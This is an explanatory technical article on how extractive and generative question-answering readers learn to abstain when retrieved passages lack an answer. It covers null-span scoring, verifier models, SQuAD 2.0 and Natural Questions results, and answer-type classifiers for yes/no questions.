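# Answerability scores and abstention: how question-answering readers predict that retrieved text contains no answer

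## Why does a reader need to predict that there is no answer?

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering factual questions from a large collection of text, such as the whole of Wikipedia, without being told which page to use. Since 2017, the usual design has combined a retriever, which searches the collection for the passages most likely to help, with a reader, which produces an answer from the question and those passages. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system of this kind, called DrQA. Its retriever matched words and word pairs to select five articles from more than five million on Wikipedia, and its reader, a neural network, picked an answer out of their paragraphs.

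A user might ask "When did the Forth Bridge open?", meaning the railway bridge near Edinburgh. A keyword retriever such as BM25, a long-standing ranking formula, favours passages that share words with the question. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues instead trained two neural networks, one for questions and one for passages. Each network turns its text into a list of 768 numbers, and the retriever ranks passages by how well their numbers match the question's. Their collection held 21 million passages of 100 words each, and a retriever of this sort usually keeps 20 to 100 of them.

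Suppose one of the passages returned for the bridge question contains the sentence "The Prince of Wales opened the railway bridge on 4 March 1890." Another is about the neighbouring road bridge, which opened in 1964. A third is about the building work: "Work on the Forth Bridge began in 1882 and employed some 4,600 men at its peak." The reader may correctly return "4 March 1890" from the first passage, but the other two don't contain the answer, and both contain a year.

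Retrievers often return passages that don't contain the answer. On real Google queries, the top 20 passages from Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever contained the answer for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. With 100 passages the figure rose to 85.4%, which still left about one question in seven with no answer in the retrieved text. The measure is also generous, because it counts a question as a success if just one passage contains the answer, even if the others are useless.

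### Why a span reader always answers

The readers in this early work were extractive, meaning that they could only copy. An extractive reader's answer is a span, a continuous stretch of words in the passage. To find it, the reader gives every word one score as a possible start of the answer and another as a possible end. The standard recipe comes from Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, which introduced the Google language model that many later readers build on. BERT turns each word $i$ of the passage into a vector $T_i$. Training on question answering adds a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$, and the score of a span from word $i$ to word $j$ is

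$$S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j .$$

The reader returns the span with the highest score, provided that its end does not come before its start.

These raw scores, or logits, can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. For the start position it is

$$P_{\text{start}}(i) = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}},$$

and the end position has a formula of the same form. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes them sum to one.

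In the passage about the building work, suppose "1882" gets a start score of 5, "4,600" gets 2 and "Forth" gets 1, with every other word low enough to ignore. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If all three scores were 8 lower, so that "1882" scored −3, the probabilities would be the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The probabilities must add up to one over the words of the passage, with no option for "the date isn't here", so some word always gets the highest probability, in this case "1882".

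When a question asks for a year and the passage contains only one, a reader can give that year a high probability even if it is wrong. In other passages with no answer, the probabilities probably do sometimes spread thinly over many spans, which would serve as a warning. Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, examined the raw span scores of a reader trained only on paragraphs containing answers, and found high scores for almost anything of the right type. For a question about the number of tree species in the rainforest, the reader scored "1,160,000", an area in square miles, above the correct "1,100" in another paragraph. For "Who was Warsz?" (a medieval nobleman), it scored Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, above the correct answer.

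The need arises largely from the training data. The original SQuAD, a large set of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, guarantees that each paragraph contains the answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) points out that on such data a model only has to select the span that seems most related to the question, and never has to check that the text supports that span as the answer. This shortcut works in training but fails when a retriever supplies text that doesn't contain the answer.

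The problem also occurs in readers that write their answers freely, so softmax over spans can't be the only cause. In *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to give the correct answer from passages that supported it, with and without distracting documents mixed in. They then removed the supporting documents and left the distractors. The model could have written "Insufficient information", but it answered every unsupported question across four datasets. When the support was present, it answered 66% of questions correctly. Li and colleagues attribute this behavior to the training loss, which had no term for unsupported passages, so a reader that abstained on them would have scored the same as one that guessed.

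A reader therefore needs both a "no answer" option and training examples in which that option is correct. In extractive readers, the option is usually an extra score that competes with the scores of the spans. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (Aperstein, Gottlib and colleagues, 2025) still describes a no-answer prediction alongside the spans as the main way question-answering models handle the problem.

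### Four situations that call for abstention

Returning "no answer" instead of an answer is called abstention, and it might be the right choice in at least four situations.

The simplest reason is a retrieval miss. The collection has a passage with the opening date, but the retriever returned the one about the building work. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, describe a real case in which a Google user wanted the DVD release date of the second season of *This Is Us*. The Wikipedia page paired with the question didn't answer it, although the date was available elsewhere.

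Sometimes the collection itself lacks the answer, and no amount of searching will help. If the collection were a railway's current timetables, the opening date of the bridge would not be in it. *Seven Failure Points*, a 2024 report on case studies of working systems, puts this "missing content" at the head of its list, and warns that a question related to the collection's subject can still draw an answer out of the system. (*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) is the full title.)

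Some questions have no answer anywhere. "When did the Forth Bridge reopen after it collapsed?" has a false premise, because it was the Tay Bridge that collapsed. Asai and Choi found "what harry potter movie came out in 2008" among real queries, but no Harry Potter film came out that year because the studio had moved its release to 2009. *CREPE* (2022) reports false premises in 25% of questions in online forums. Other queries are too ill-formed to answer, such as "the judds love can build a bridge album", which names a record but asks nothing about it.

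Finally, the reader may get the answer wrong even when the passage contains it. Asked when the bridge opened and given "The bridge opened on 4 March 1890, eight years after work began in 1882", a weak reader might return "1882". A person could easily answer from this passage, so the error comes entirely from the reader.

A no-answer label applies to one question paired with one passage. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) defines the task as deciding whether the given text contains sufficient information to answer. In one of its examples, the question asks what architecture came after Early Gothic, but the passage only covers what came before. The label fits both retrieval misses and missing content, since no passage has the answer if the collection lacks it. The label doesn't show which of the two occurred. After a retrieval miss, it makes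 sense to search again, but when the content is missing, the user needs to be told that the collection doesn't contain the answer.

Questions with false premises are also usually labelled unanswerable, since no accurate passage gives the date of an event that never happened, but "no answer" is a rather poor reply to them. *CREPE* argues that such questions can be answered by correcting the premise, and *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) counts either a refusal or a challenge to the premise as good behaviour.

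If the passage contains the answer, such as "4 March 1890", the correct label is "answerable" even when the reader gets the question wrong. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, therefore distinguish unanswerable questions from selective prediction. With unanswerable questions, the goal is to abstain when no system or person could infer the answer from the passage. In selective prediction, the goal is to abstain when this particular model would be wrong, so the model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. The same confidence score may not work well for both goals. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that the confidence of current language models separates right answers from wrong ones much better than it identifies unanswerable questions.

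### Counting the mistakes

A threshold is the value that a score must reach before the system gives an answer. The table shows an invented system that uses a town's website to answer questions. For each question, the reader produces its best span and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system answers if the confidence is at least 0.65.

| Question | Answer in the passages? | Best span | Confidence | Outcome |
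|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does the library open on Saturday? | Yes | Right | 0.95 | Right answer |
| Who runs the swimming pool? | Yes | Right | 0.92 | Right answer |
| What does a parking permit cost? | Yes | Right | 0.88 | Right answer |
| Which bus goes to the hospital? | No | Wrong | 0.81 | Unsupported answer |
| Where is the recycling centre? | Yes | Right | 0.77 | Right answer |
| When was the town hall finished? | Yes | Wrong | 0.70 | Wrong answer |
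| Who designed the war memorial? | Yes | Right | 0.60 | False abstention |
| How deep is the harbour? | No | Wrong | 0.45 | Correct abstention |
| Why did the cinema close? (It is still open.) | No | Wrong | 0.30 | Correct abstention |
| Who is the deputy mayor? | Yes | Wrong | 0.20 | False abstention |

An unsupported answer is one that the system gives when the passages contain no answer, as with the hospital bus. A false abstention is the opposite mistake, in which the system gives no answer although the passages contain one. The deputy mayor case counts as a false abstention because the passages contained the name, but the reader would have answered wrongly, so abstaining was better for the user. Whether it counts as a failure depends on which of Kamath and colleagues' two goals we apply.

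Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, here six out of ten, or 60%. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, here two out of six, or 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 leaves three answers, all of them right, so risk falls to zero. But coverage falls to 30%, and false abstentions rise from two to four. With no threshold, the system answers every question and gets half of them wrong.

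A reader is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. The six answers above the threshold have an average confidence of 0.84, and only 67% of them are right. That would suggest overconfidence, but six answers are too few to judge by. Measures of selective prediction generally don't capture calibration because, as Kamath and colleagues note, they depend only on the order of the scores. Halving both the threshold and every confidence in the table would leave the system answering the same questions with the same risk, but would change its calibration.

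Unsupported answers and false abstentions have to be considered together, because a system can avoid one by committing the other. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) tested several retrieval systems on 51 questions about a document, five of which the document did not answer. A system with neural retrieval of the kind Karpukhin and colleagues introduced answered four of those five anyway. An agentic system, in which a language model directs the search, answered none of the five, but it also abstained on eight questions that the document did answer. Five unanswerable questions are too few to rank the systems, but they are enough to show that a perfect record on one kind of error can be misleading.

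### The two main datasets

Most methods for predicting "no answer" were developed on two datasets. Rajpurkar and colleagues released one of them, SQuAD 2.0, in 2018. It combines the original SQuAD with 53,775 unanswerable questions that crowdworkers wrote to look answerable. About a third of its training questions and half of its test questions have no answer in the accompanying paragraph.

*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) pairs real Google queries with Wikipedia pages. Annotators looked on each page for a long answer, usually a paragraph, and for a short answer, which could be a span of text or a plain yes or no. They found no long answer for 51% of the questions. The dataset keeps those questions because Kwiatkowski and colleagues consider deciding whether to answer a core part of the task.

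## How is a span-extracting reader trained to say "no answer"?

Aubet, Danks and Zhu (2019), in *EQuANt (Enhanced Question Answer Network)*, took a reader trained only on answerable questions and ran it on SQuAD 2.0. The highest start and end probabilities that it gave to any word were lower on average for the unanswerable questions. A threshold on the best span's probability would therefore catch some of them without any change to the training. But it would miss those where the reader gives a wrong span a high probability, such as "1882" in the passage about building the Forth Bridge. Since 2017, researchers have instead trained an explicit "no answer" output.

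Researchers usually compare these designs by their F1 score on SQuAD 2.0. F1 measures the word overlap between the reader's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 100 and any answer scores 0. Half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a system that always abstained would score about 50. People score 89.5. Most comparisons between versions of one system use the development set, which contains labelled questions that researchers keep out of training.

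### A "no answer" option among the spans

Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, wanted to fill in a database of facts by putting questions to single sentences. For the question "Who is Angela Merkel married to?", a reader should return nothing from a sentence about her job. They took BiDAF, a span reader from 2016, and added one trainable number, $b$, to the end of its list of start scores and its list of end scores. If $s_i$ is the start score of word $i$ and $g_j$ is the end score of word $j$, the probability of "no answer" is

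$$P(\text{no answer}) = \frac{e^{b}}{e^{b} + \sum_i e^{s_i}} \cdot \frac{e^{b}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{g_j}} .$$

The reader has an added position that represents "no answer", and it abstains when the probability of that position exceeds the probability of the best span. The loss is still the negative log-probability of the correct start and end. When the sentence has no answer, the correct start and end are both the added position.

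In the passage about the building work, the start scores were 5 for "1882", 2 for "4,600" and 1 for "Forth". With $b = 3$, softmax gives "1882" a probability of 0.83 and the "no answer" position 0.11. If all three word scores drop by 8, the "no answer" probability rises to 0.997. Without $b$, the same drop did not change the probabilities. With $b$, training can teach the reader to lower all its word scores when a passage lacks the answer, and $b$ acts as a learned threshold that the best span's score must exceed.

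Levy and colleagues trained a reader on about a million examples, half of them without an answer. They then examined 40 unanswerable examples about kinds of fact that were absent from the training data. The reader wrongly answered three of them. Two of those three were among the 14 whose sentence contained a wrong answer of the right type, as when a question about John McCain's wife comes with a sentence naming Sarah Palin as his running mate.

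The number $b$ is the same for every question. Clark and Gardner replaced it with a score $z$, which their reader computes afresh for each question and paragraph. Ordinary span training uses one softmax over starts and another over ends. Multiplying the two gives a single softmax over all pairs of a start $i$ and an end $j$, in which each pair has the score $s_i + g_j$. Clark and Gardner put $z$ into that softmax as one more option, so the loss is

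$$L = -\log \frac{(1-\delta)\,e^{z} + \delta\, e^{s_k + g_l}}{e^{z} + \sum_i \sum_j e^{s_i + g_j}} ,$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if the paragraph contains the answer, from word $k$ to word $l$, and 0 if it doesn't. Written out for the two labels, this is

$$L_{\delta=1} = -\log \frac{e^{s_k + g_l}}{e^{z} + \sum_i \sum_j e^{s_i + g_j}}, \qquad L_{\delta=0} = -\log \frac{e^{z}}{e^{z} + \sum_i \sum_j e^{s_i + g_j}} .$$

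(Their preprint prints the exponent as the product $s_k g_l$. The algebra requires a sum, because $e^{s_k} \cdot e^{g_l} = e^{s_k + g_l}$, and elsewhere they define a span's score as its start score plus its end score.)

Suppose one span scores 7, $z$ is 5 and every other span scores low enough to ignore. The span then has a probability of 0.88 and "no answer" has 0.12. If the span is correct, the loss is 0.13. If the paragraph has no answer, the loss is 2.13, and training reduces it by raising $z$ and lowering the span's score.

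To compute $z$, the reader first takes a weighted average of the vectors $h_i$ that represent the words internally, using the start probabilities as weights:

$$v_1 = \sum_i p_i h_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

The words most likely to start the answer therefore get the most weight. A second average, $v_2$, uses the end scores in the same way, and a third, $v_3$, uses weights that the reader learns separately for this purpose. A two-layer network with 80 hidden units takes the three vectors, joined end to end, and outputs only $z$.

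The extra option barely changed F1 on the original SQuAD, lowering it from 80.8 to 80.7. Unlike Levy and colleagues' fixed $b$, however, $z$ varies from paragraph to paragraph, so it can rise or fall together with the span scores without changing any probability. Only the gap between $z$ and a span's score has a definite meaning, and, as Clark and Gardner acknowledge, raw scores from different paragraphs remain hard to compare.

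Neither design did well on SQuAD 2.0, where the passage for each unanswerable question contains a tempting wrong answer. *Stochastic Answer Networks for SQuAD 2.0* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) lists test scores of 62.1 F1 for BiDAF with a no-answer option and 62.3 for Clark and Gardner's reader, not far above the 50 a system would get by always abstaining. Adding ELMo, an early set of pretrained word representations, raised the second score to 66.3. Rajpurkar and colleagues stress how far a strong system's score fell, from 86 on the original SQuAD to 66 on the new version.

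### BERT's null span

BERT made the option simpler still. Every input to BERT begins with a special token, written [CLS], which stands for no word in the text. BERT's layers pass information between all the tokens, so the final vector for [CLS], called $C$, can reflect the whole question and passage. Devlin and colleagues treat "no answer" as a span that starts and ends at [CLS], and score it with the same start vector $S$ and end vector $E$ as any other span:

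$$s_{\text{null}} = S \cdot C + E \cdot C .$$

The model gains no new parameters. The loss is also the same as before, except that [CLS] joins the list of possible starts and ends, and is the correct choice for both when the question has no answer. At test time, the reader answers only if

$$\max_{j \ge i}\,(S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j) > s_{\text{null}} + \tau ,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that Devlin and colleagues chose to give the best F1 on the development set.

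Suppose the null span scores 3.0 and the best real span scores 4.2. With $\tau = 0$, the real span must exceed 3.0, so the reader answers. With $\tau = 1.5$, it must exceed 4.5, so the reader abstains. The answerability score is the real span's score minus the null span's score, here 1.2, and the reader answers only if it exceeds $\tau$. Since [CLS] provides only one alternative to a span, a reader that must also answer "yes" or "no" needs more outputs.

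Using only this rule to abstain, the large version of BERT scored 83.1 F1 on the test set, compared with 78.0 for the best system without BERT.

### Verifiers that check for an answer separately

In all of these designs, "no answer" competes with the spans, but the reader never picks a span and then checks it. In *Read + Verify*, written shortly before BERT appeared, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2018) regarded this as a serious gap. They argued that people tend to find a plausible answer first and then look for anything that contradicts it. The contradiction often lies in a few words. If a question asks about the decline of the rainforests and a sentence in the passage describes how they spread, comparing that sentence with the question is enough, and the rest of the passage is a distraction.

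The criticism is slightly unfair to Clark and Gardner's reader, because its $z$ depends heavily on the words where the most likely spans start and end. But $z$ is still a single score for the whole paragraph, and the reader never compares one chosen answer with the question.

In Hu and colleagues' system, a reader picks a candidate span and computes a no-answer probability from $z$. A second model, the verifier, receives the question, the candidate and the sentence containing it, and computes its own no-answer probability. The system averages the two probabilities and abstains if the average exceeds a threshold.

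The verifier needs a candidate answer for every question, but a reader trained with the joint loss alone never learns to supply one when the answer is missing. Hu and colleagues therefore add an "independent span loss", which trains a second set of start and end scores that don't compete with $z$. For unanswerable questions, its target is the plausible wrong answer that crowdworkers marked in SQuAD 2.0. At test time, the reader averages the span probabilities from both sets of scores.

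They also add an "independent no-answer loss", which trains $z$ as a prediction in its own right:

$$L_{\text{na}} = -(1-\delta)\log \sigma(z) - \delta \log(1 - \sigma(z)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The span loss and no-answer loss address a conflict inside the shared softmax. Its probabilities sum to one, so an overconfident span lowers the probability of "no answer" even if the evidence about answerability hasn't changed. The full loss is the joint loss plus the no-answer loss plus 0.3 times the span loss.

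Adding both extra losses raised the reader's F1 on the development set from 71.9 to 73.7, without a verifier. The no-answer loss seems responsible for the improvement. Adding only the span loss lowered F1 to 71.4, perhaps because that loss rewards confidence in wrong spans.

For the verifier itself, Hu and colleagues tried three designs:

- A sequential model, which lays out the sentence, the question and the candidate as one string of text and classifies it with GPT, OpenAI's first pretrained language model.
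- An interactive model, which encodes the sentence and the question separately, marks the words that belong to the candidate, matches each word with the relevant words of the other text, and classifies the result.
- A hybrid, which joins the outputs of both and passes them to one classifier.

On their own, the three models judged answerability correctly 74.5%, 74.6% and 76.2% of the time. Combining the reader with the sequential, interactive or hybrid model raised F1 from 73.7 to 74.4, 74.2 or 74.8, respectively.

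With the hybrid verifier, false abstentions fell from 13.2% to 10.9% of all questions, but unsupported answers rose slightly, from 9.9% to 10.3%, even though the verifier was meant to catch them. The balance between the two errors depends partly on the threshold, which Hu and colleagues tuned for F1, so a stricter setting might have produced a different pattern.

They also examined 50 unanswerable questions that the full system still got wrong. None involved a negation and 8% involved an antonym, compared with 9% and 20% of unanswerable questions in the dataset. Questions where the passage neither supports nor contradicts an answer, or that set a condition nothing in the passage meets, made up 46% of the errors but 28% of the dataset. This limits what such a verifier can do after a retrieval miss, since a passage that doesn't address the question probably contains no word that signals the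 answer is missing.

### Building the check into the reader

Hu and colleagues trained their reader and verifier separately. Liu and colleagues instead put both tasks into one model. They appended a dummy word, NULL, to each passage as the "no answer" span, and trained a classifier on top of the reader's internal layers to predict whether the question is unanswerable. The total loss was the span loss plus the classifier's loss.

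Training the reader and classifier together raised F1 on the development set from 70.7 to 72.2, even when the classifier was not used in the final decision. Forcing an abstention whenever the classifier put the probability of "unanswerable" above 0.5 raised F1 further, to 72.7. Most of the gain therefore came from the effect of joint training on the shared layers. The forced abstentions added little because the classifier usually also predicted "unanswerable" when the reader predicted NULL.

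Sun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *U-Net*, took the same idea further. Their model reads the question and the passage as one sequence, with an artificial token called the universal node between them. The node starts as a random vector and collects information from both sides. Recurrent layers, which pass information along the sequence in both directions, run through it, and it takes part in the attention from question to passage and from passage to question. After these layers, U-Net has three outputs:

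- The answer pointer gives start and end probabilities for the words of the passage.
- The no-answer pointer is the same mechanism aimed at the universal node, which is the correct target when the question has no answer.
- The answer verifier estimates whether the question is answerable. Its input joins a summary of the question, the universal node and two averages of the passage, which use the start and end probabilities as weights.

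For an answerable question, the loss is the sum of the answer pointer's loss and the verifier's. For an unanswerable question, it is the sum of the verifier's loss, the no-answer pointer's, and that of an auxiliary pointer that learns to find the plausible wrong answer. All the losses have equal weight. At test time, Sun and colleagues discard the no-answer and auxiliary pointers. The answer pointer proposes a span, and the verifier alone decides whether to return it.

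U-Net reached 74.0 F1 on the development set, compared with 71.4 without the universal node and 68.5 without the verifier. Removing the verifier lowered F1 by 5.5 points, but U-Net relies on it entirely to decide when to abstain. Adding a verifier to a reader that already had a working no-answer score would probably help less. The verifier classified 80.2% of questions correctly when trained jointly with the rest of the model, and 67.1% when trained alone. Sun and colleagues found that joint training made span extraction slightly worse.

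### Retro-Reader and the strong encoders

By 2020, models built on pretrained encoders such as BERT, which turn text into vectors, held the top places on the leaderboard. In *Retrospective Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Zhang, Yang and Zhao (2020) asked whether adding a verifier to these encoders still helped. Their Retro-Reader is modeled on how people skim a text and then read it closely.

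The "sketchy reading" module is an encoder with a classifier on its [CLS] vector. It produces one logit for "answerable" and one for "unanswerable", and subtracting the first from the second gives an external score. The "intensive reading" module is another encoder, which finds spans in BERT's manner. Its training loss gives equal weight to finding the span and to a second answerability classifier. Subtracting the best span's score from the null score gives a second measure of unanswerability, and Retro-Reader combines the two:

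$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_{\text{null}} - s_{\text{best}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{logit}_{\text{unanswerable}} - \text{logit}_{\text{answerable}}) .$$

A high $v$ means that the answer is probably missing, so the reader should answer only when $v$ is below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues print this inequality backwards. Their example shows that this is a mistake, because the reader correctly abstains with a no-answer score of 1.73, a best-span score of 0.03 and a threshold of −0.98.

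The modules' names are rather misleading, because the sketchy module reads the whole passage with its own full-sized encoder and the two modules run in parallel. Zhang and colleagues first planned to run them in sequence, but found that the parallel version performed about as well. *Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020), a survey of the field, describes the sketchy module as trained only for the answerability decision. The module never receives the candidate span, so Retro-Reader doesn't make the check that Hu and colleagues had called for.

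Some of Retro-Reader's gain comes from using two models. With ALBERT, a successor to BERT, F1 on the development set was 90.2 for one ordinary reader, 90.6 for two ordinary readers combined and 90.9 for Retro-Reader. The design may therefore account for only 0.3 of the 0.7-point gain. *Integrating Semantic Information into Sketchy Reading Module of Retro-Reader* (2023) later adapted it to Vietnamese.

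### How much does a verifier add?

The table compares readers with and without a verifier on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, ordered by F1 without the verifier. Hu and colleagues built on the Mnemonic Reader, and ELECTRA is another successor to BERT.

| Reader | Source of the comparison | F1 without verifier | F1 with verifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Gardner's reader | Hu and colleagues | 64.8 | 69.2 | 4.4 |
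| The same, with ELMo | Hu and colleagues | 67.6 | 70.7 | 3.1 |
| U-Net | Sun and colleagues | 68.5 | 74.0 | 5.5 |
| Mnemonic Reader | Hu and colleagues | 69.1 | 71.5 | 2.4 |
| Stochastic Answer Network | Liu and colleagues | 70.7 | 72.7 | 2.0 |
| Mnemonic Reader with ELMo | Hu and colleagues | 73.7 | 74.8 | 1.1 |
| BERT | Zhang and colleagues | 81.7 | 82.5 | 0.8 |
| ALBERT | Zhang and colleagues | 90.2 | 90.9 | 0.7 |
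| ELECTRA | Zhang and colleagues | 90.6 | 91.3 | 0.7 |

Apart from U-Net, the gain shrinks steadily as the reader improves. Replacing BERT with ALBERT and keeping the plain null-span rule added 8.5 points, about ten times as much as adding a verifier to BERT. ALBERT with no verifier scored 90.9 on the test set, above the human score. A strong encoder seems able to learn much of what the verifiers were built to supply. This makes sense because BERT's attention lets the [CLS] vector draw on every word of the question and passage, including the mismatched words that Hu and colleagues wanted a separate model to find.

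Verifiers can still help strong encoders. ALBERT had fewer than 10 points left to gain, and Retro-Reader gained about 7% of them. The hybrid verifier gained about 4% of the points left for the Mnemonic Reader with ELMo. Zhang and colleagues' improvements for ALBERT and ELECTRA were also statistically significant (p < 0.01). For someone building an extractive reader, the null span is the obvious place to start, since a second encoder adds a lot of computation for a small gain.

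The case for checking the chosen span is weaker than the case for verifiers in general. Only Hu and colleagues' verifier, among the designs in the table, tests a single selected answer against the question. *Meta Answering for Machine Reading* (Börschinger, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2019) later tried the idea again on Natural Questions, using a second BERT model to choose among a BERT reader's five best candidates or abstain. The second model saw the question, the page title and the candidates, but none of the surrounding text. F1 on the test set rose from 56.6 to 58.9.

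Almost none of this improvement came from better abstention. On the development set, the share of abstentions that were correct went from 78.2% to 78.4%, while the share of answers that were correct rose from 59.6% to 63.1%. Börschinger and colleagues examined 36 cases where a wrong answer became right. In 25 of them, the second model only picked a better-trimmed version of the same phrase, such as "Major General Clarence L. Tinker" with or without "Oklahoma native" in front.

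Five people also did the second model's task, in some rounds with a few words of context around each candidate. They found more of the correct answers than the model did, by looking further down the list. But they were also much more likely to accept a plausible candidate when the question had no answer, which counts against Hu and colleagues' argument from how people read.

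## How do yes and no answers fit beside spans and "no answer"?

BERT's null span lets a reader return either a span or nothing, and neither answers a question such as "Is the Forth Bridge a railway bridge?" If the passage contains the sentence "The Prince of Wales opened the railway bridge on 4 March 1890", the answer is yes, but there is no "yes" to copy. The closest span, "railway bridge", is only evidence for the answer. If another passage happened to contain the word "no", as in "no trains ran that winter", a reader that copied it would be right only by accident.

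A reader that handles these questions needs an answer-type classifier as well as span scores. The classifier is a small output layer, usually on top of the final [CLS] vector, that gives one logit to each kind of answer, such as "span", "yes", "no" and "no answer". If "span" has the highest logit, the start and end scores determine which words to extract. Aperstein and colleagues still described the same choice between a span, a yes/no response and NULL in 2025.

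Many readers had no component for yes/no answers, probably because yes/no questions are rare in the main datasets. Rosenthal, Bornea and colleagues (2021) reported in *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* that these questions made up 1% to 10% of three widely used datasets, and that most systems largely ignored them.

### Five labels for Natural Questions

In *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions*, Alberti, Lee and Collins (2019) trained a reader with an answer-type classifier but didn't use the classifier to choose answers. BERT can read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and the Wikipedia pages in Natural Questions are much longer. Alberti and colleagues therefore cut each page into overlapping windows, about 30 per question, and gave each window a label and a target span.

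| Label | What the window contains | Target span |
|---|---|---|
| Short | All the marked short answers | The smallest span that covers them |
| Yes or no (two labels) | The paragraph that supports a yes/no answer | The whole paragraph |
| Long | The paragraph that answers the question, with no short answer marked | The whole paragraph |
| No-answer | None of these | [CLS] |

After discarding most of the "no-answer" windows, they trained BERT with a loss that sums three terms, for the correct start $s$, the correct end $e$ and the correct type $t$:

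$$L = -\log p_{\text{start}}(s) - \log p_{\text{end}}(e) - \log p_{\text{type}}(t) .$$

If the reader gives the correct start a probability of 0.8, the correct end 0.5 and the correct type 0.9, the loss is 0.22 + 0.69 + 0.11 = 1.02.

At test time, the reader ranks every span on the page by

$$g(s,e) = f_{\text{start}}(s) + f_{\text{end}}(e) - f_{\text{start}}(\text{[CLS]}) - f_{\text{end}}(\text{[CLS]}) ,$$

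where $f$ stands for a logit. This is the answerability score from BERT's null-span rule. It is also a log-odds, because dividing the span's probability by the null span's cancels the softmax totals and leaves only the logits. Suppose a span has a start logit of 5 and an end logit of 4, and [CLS] has 3 for each. Then $g$ is 3, and the span is $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as the null span.

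The score $g$ does not use the type probabilities. To keep the baseline simple, Alberti and colleagues had the reader always return a span and relied on the dataset's official scoring script to set the thresholds that turned weak predictions into "no answer". The system therefore never output "yes" or "no". At best, it could respond to a yes/no question by returning the supporting paragraph, which would count as a correct long answer but a wrong short one. They expected that using the type outputs for these questions would improve the system.

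The omission mattered little on this dataset because only about 1% of the questions have a yes/no answer. Yin, Small and colleagues (2020) report in *Summary-Oriented Question Generation for Informational Queries* that 36% of the questions have a short answer, including yes and no, so yes/no questions make up roughly 3% of those. The classifier may have helped indirectly, since training it also changes the layers that produce the span scores. Liu and colleagues saw a similar gain from their answerability classifier, but Alberti and colleagues did not report a comparison without the type term.

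Yin and colleagues later used the same reader to check computer-written questions about news articles. They used the log-odds to measure whether an article answered a question, and compared the reader's probabilities for the "long" and "short" types to estimate how long an answer the question called for. They then asked people to judge the questions for 943 articles. For their two question generators, the log-odds correlated at 0.15 and 0.11 with the judgment that a short span answered the question, but at only 0.04 and 0.03 with the judgment that the entire article could serve as the answer. The correlations with the judgment that the article held no answer were −0.15 and −0.12.

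All of these correlations are weak, probably partly because the reader was trained on Wikipedia rather than news and because Yin and colleagues included cases where the judges disagreed. But it makes sense that a score built only from spans would respond least to answers that aren't short phrases.

### One threshold for two kinds of score

Qi, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Answering Open-Domain Questions of Varying Reasoning Steps from Text*, did use the classifier to choose answers. Their system, IRRR (Iterative Retriever, Reader, and Reranker), handles questions that may need several pages, such as "What is the population of Mark Twain's hometown?" It had to output "yes" and "no" because some questions in HotpotQA, one of its training sets, have those answers.

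IRRR's classifier has four labels: SPAN, YES, NO and NOANSWER. When the text has no answer, training also teaches the start and end scores to pick [CLS], so the reader learns "no answer" in two places. Qi and colleagues define answerability as a log-likelihood ratio between the most likely answer and NOANSWER, and also use it to decide when to stop retrieving text. For a "yes", it is simply the difference between two of the classifier's logits:

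$$A_{\text{yes}} = \ell_{\text{YES}} - \ell_{\text{NOANSWER}} .$$

A "no" works the same way, with $\ell_{\text{NO}}$ in place of $\ell_{\text{YES}}$. For a span, the formula adds half the lead that the chosen start and end have over [CLS]:

$$A_{\text{span}} = \ell_{\text{SPAN}} - \ell_{\text{NOANSWER}} + \frac{f_{\text{start}}(s) - f_{\text{start}}(\text{[CLS]})}{2} + \frac{f_{\text{end}}(e) - f_{\text{end}}(\text{[CLS]})}{2} .$$

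The last two terms are half of Alberti and colleagues' $g$. Suppose the SPAN logit is 2.0 and the NOANSWER logit is 1.0, with the same start and end logits as before (5.0 and 4.0, against 3.0 and 3.0 at [CLS]). The answerability is

$$(2.0 - 1.0) + \frac{5.0 - 3.0}{2} + \frac{4.0 - 3.0}{2} = 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 .$$

For another question, where YES has a logit of 1.4 and NOANSWER again has 1.0, the answerability is only 0.4, compared with 2.5 for the span. Part of this difference is real, because the classifier's logit for SPAN is 1.0 above NOANSWER and its logit for YES is only 0.4 above. But the other 1.5 points of the span's score come from terms that a yes/no answer doesn't have.

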